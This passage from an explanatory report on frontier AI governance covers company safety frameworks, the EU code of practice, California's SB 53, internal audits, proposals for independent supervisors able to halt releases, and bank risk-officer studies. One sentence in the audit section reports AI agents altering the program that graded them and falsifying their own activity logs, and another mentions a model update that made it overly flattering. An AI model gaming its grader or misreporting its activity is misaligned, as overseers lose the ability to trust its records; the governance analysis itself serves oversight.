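A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%. It could copy Microsoft's named risk owners and internal audit, OpenAI's board committee, Anthropic's risk officer, and the management risk committee of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42's committee includes the general counsel and the head of technology risk. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.) A company that copied the best practice on every criterion for analysing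 risks would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of analysis may not exist yet, whereas banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and auditors.

These grades are based on the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI earned 90% for a board committee that has never publicly stopped a release. A company with good practices but a framework with little detail would score badly. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although the two have nearly the same score in the table.

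The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model, but the September 2025 version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to work out who at Google could hold back a model. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI explained these changes.

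### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a code of practice to meet these duties or show in another way that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Commitment 8 of the code concerns responsibility inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signatory must decide and document who will assess whether it identifies, reduces and monitors severe risks properly. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories must also give the people responsible adequate resources, including computing power. A safety team that keeps losing chips to the product side could cite this requirement in its next budget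 request, an option OpenAI's Superalignment team did not have.

A company could satisfy this commitment by making a head of risk responsible for an assessment without giving that person the authority to act on it. The head of risk could send the board an alarming report and the launch could still go ahead.

Since 2 August 2026, European law has allowed the European Commission to take enforcement action that includes recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This power is much stronger than any outside evaluator's. But a recall comes after customers have begun to use the model, and it cannot retrieve copies of a model that anyone could download.

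### American laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Under the statute's text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*, the company must describe its internal governance and how it judges its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents.

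These duties require a company to describe who decides, and it may answer that the chief executive does. But the company must also "comply with" what it writes, so it can create a legally enforceable veto by promising one. If it writes that no model will be released without its safety officer's signature, releasing one without the signature breaks the law. Its lawyers will probably prefer to avoid that risk by writing that the officer "may be consulted".

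The fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the earlier example of a two-week delay, the new model would bring in $7 billion a year, or about $19 million a day, which would cover the maximum fine in about 75 minutes. Bad publicity and whistleblowers' evidence in other lawsuits could cost the company much more than the fine.

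California's legislators seem to have known that disclosure would not be enough. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that they intended to increase transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

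The rules are especially loose about models that only employees use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and that the European code requires companies to describe how they use a model to develop others. Neither specifies what a company must disclose about this use. Charnock and colleagues would ask each company which uses it forbids, who has access, how it would respond to worrying behaviour, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The answers would at least show a regulator where a person could step in.

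New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to report to regulators, according to Charnock and colleagues. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits. Regulators can learn of problems from reports, and auditors can find that a company has broken its own rules, but neither duty by itself gives anyone inside the company the power to stop a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Microsoft was not among the original signatories. A board committee could have a veto, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does on paper, or it could only receive reports. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce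 it, so a company that ignored its own committee would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House.

### What an internal auditor could check

An internal audit department could tell a board whether the company's safety rules work in practice. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues discuss four choices for an AI company setting one up: what the auditors check, who employs them, how often they return and what they may see.

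The auditors could check the models, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities reflects how a model behaves. This is the most direct way to find a danger, but it needs rare specialists and delays releases, and the results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors could instead check the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, such as who may approve a release and who may override a warning. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay accurate longest, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not fixed.

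A useful audit of stop authority would therefore need to establish that a named person can order a halt and that the order stops the machines. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could order an unannounced drill of the Control Room and time it, including the time staff spend deciding whether they are allowed to act. Nvidia's framework already promises regular safety drills, according to Stelling and colleagues.

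Auditors employed by the company know it well and keep sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may not trust them, and some may check controls that they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but sensitive information has to leave the company, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a chief audit executive who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. A young company does not have to build a whole department at once. The British bank Monzo started with outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

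Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so about three releases would occur between annual audits. After an incident, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. They can also use software to check records continuously, but someone must also check the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Automated audits would therefore need records that the models cannot edit.

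One objection to giving auditors access is that information may leak. Organisation charts and policies are fairly harmless, but they show an auditor only what the company intends. She needs interviews and incident records to learn what happens in practice. She may also need logs, test results or even model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to check the models, and a thief who obtained the weights could cause great harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest closed rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. OpenAI used similar limits when it let Apollo Research read the reasoning of two models in 2025. An auditor who cannot get the access she needs should state that her assurance is limited, so that the board does not mistake it for approval.

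The auditor still cannot stop a release. Even if she tells the directors that nobody ran the required tests, they can let the launch go ahead. Her work helps only if the directors are willing to use it, and at Meta or SpaceX the founder can replace directors who are.

Stix and colleagues propose that each company create a board to oversee internal deployment and a team to do the daily monitoring and review. The two bodies would supervise decisions about who may use a powerful model inside the company and for what, which is where OpenAI's problems of 2026 began.

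### Naming the person who said yes

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose gradually giving an outsider some of the power to stop a model. A company would first publish who decides, then sign a contract giving the outsider that power. Legislators would eventually make the arrangement binding.

The company would begin by recording every important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would list the evidence, the objections and the decision-maker's name, and state whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened. The public would get a summary naming the decision-maker, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object without suffering for it.

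Such a record could settle the dispute over how clearly staff warned OpenAI about the April 2025 update that made its model too flattering, because it would show what they wrote, who read it and why that person went ahead.

Holding executives personally responsible can also make them timid, because they may choose whatever will be easiest to defend later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge executives on how they made a decision rather than on its outcome. An executive who answered a warning in writing and was wrong would have a defence, but one who ignored the warning would not. They acknowledge that this reduces the problem without removing it, since reviewers who know about a disaster will find it hard to ignore when judging the decision.

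They would also have companies register their AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date would provide a limited way to stop agents by default, even if nobody notices a problem.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

The supervisor would be a team inside the company with the same access as employees. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the teams, so that no company could punish its team by cutting the budget. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

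The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. METR at Anthropic and the embedded assessors at OpenAI have some of the access the supervisor would have, but none of these powers. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly.

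A supervisor who did this job well would still look wrong in most of the cases where they stopped a release. Suppose 1,000 releases come up for review and 20 are dangerous. If the supervisor stops 90% of the dangerous ones (18) and 10% of the safe ones (98), then 98 of the 116 stops, more than five in six, are unnecessary.

Under the cost assumptions in the earlier example, each two-week stop costs the company $268 million, so the 116 stops cost about $31 billion. If two weeks are enough to fix a dangerous model, and each dangerous model would otherwise have had a 10% chance of causing an accident, the stops prevent 1.8 accidents on average. Each accident would cost the companies $5 billion and society $100 billion, so preventing them saves the companies $9 billion, much less than the stops cost them, and saves society $180 billion. The companies would therefore gain financially by getting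 rid of a supervisor whom everyone else should want to keep, which is a strong reason not to let them choose or pay her.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work to another country. They propose that the stop powers take effect only after enough companies have signed, so that no company would be alone in accepting them. This would make signing easier, but it would not prevent a company from escaping the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that only legislation can do that.

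Capture is a harder problem, because supervisors would depend on the company for information, and many of the people qualified for the job have worked at an AI company or would like to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company. They also describe how Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and took many measures, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone could review those too.

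### Time to build and time to check

Even a supervisor with the courage to stop a model needs time to understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The team would decide what the review must cover before starting.

In an invented example, a company builds a model every 80 days, and a single team needs 90 days to check each one. The first review ends 90 days after the model is ready. The delay grows by 10 days with each model, so the tenth review ends 180 days after its model is ready. By then the company has finished two newer models, possibly with help from the tenth before its review was complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt".

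Checking doesn't always have to be faster than building, and the company could hire a second team. The length of a review doesn't show how good it is, but the published times are a warning that the reviewers are falling behind. The company would also have to state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step, so that it couldn't shorten the reviews to make the figures look good. For the same reason, the supervisor would time both the building and the checking.

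Rosenbacke and colleagues answer the complaint about slower work by arguing that hospitals and banks will prefer to buy from a company that can show who checked its model. They admit that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and investors ask who checked the model, and buyers will probably ask mostly about failures that would hurt them.

Publishing only part of the record also limits leaks of information that would help attackers. A record of a worrying test describes a weakness they could use, and a chart of who can stop what shows them whom to pressure. But if the evidence stays with the supervisor, outsiders have to trust her. Some companies will also complete the paperwork without changing anything, so the proposal calls for a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested.

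Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted it. They give fifty older examples, from football referees to the two keys that launch a nuclear missile, which they say illustrate the idea but do not show that it would work for AI.

### Evidence from banks

Studies of banks in the 2007–2008 financial crisis come closer to a test. Banks also have staff who earn money by taking risks and staff whose job is to restrain them, and the crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk.

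In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful the risk managers were at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. Their index included whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Pay is a good measure of authority because a bank can give anyone a title but will rarely ignore someone it pays like a top executive.

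They compared the index with each company's "tail risk", the average loss on its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. During the crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

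*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks' share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly either unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

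Neither study proves that the risk officers caused the better results. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans that it would have made without her. Each study covers one country and depends heavily on one crisis.

The comparison with AI has further limits. A bank's risk officer can use decades of data on loans that went bad, while an AI company has few accidents to learn from. The risk officer also has the backing of regulators who can close the bank. Most safety staff at AI companies have no backer with comparable power. Above all, both studies measure success largely by shareholders' financial gains, so they cannot show that strong risk managers would protect people outside the company at its expense.

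The results still suggest that, in an AI company's rules, a title and an independent board are weak signs, while the safety chief's rank, pay and line to the board are better ones. A company can improve all three without delaying a model or giving up any chips. The officer's role also matters. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's 2025 policy whether its Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them.
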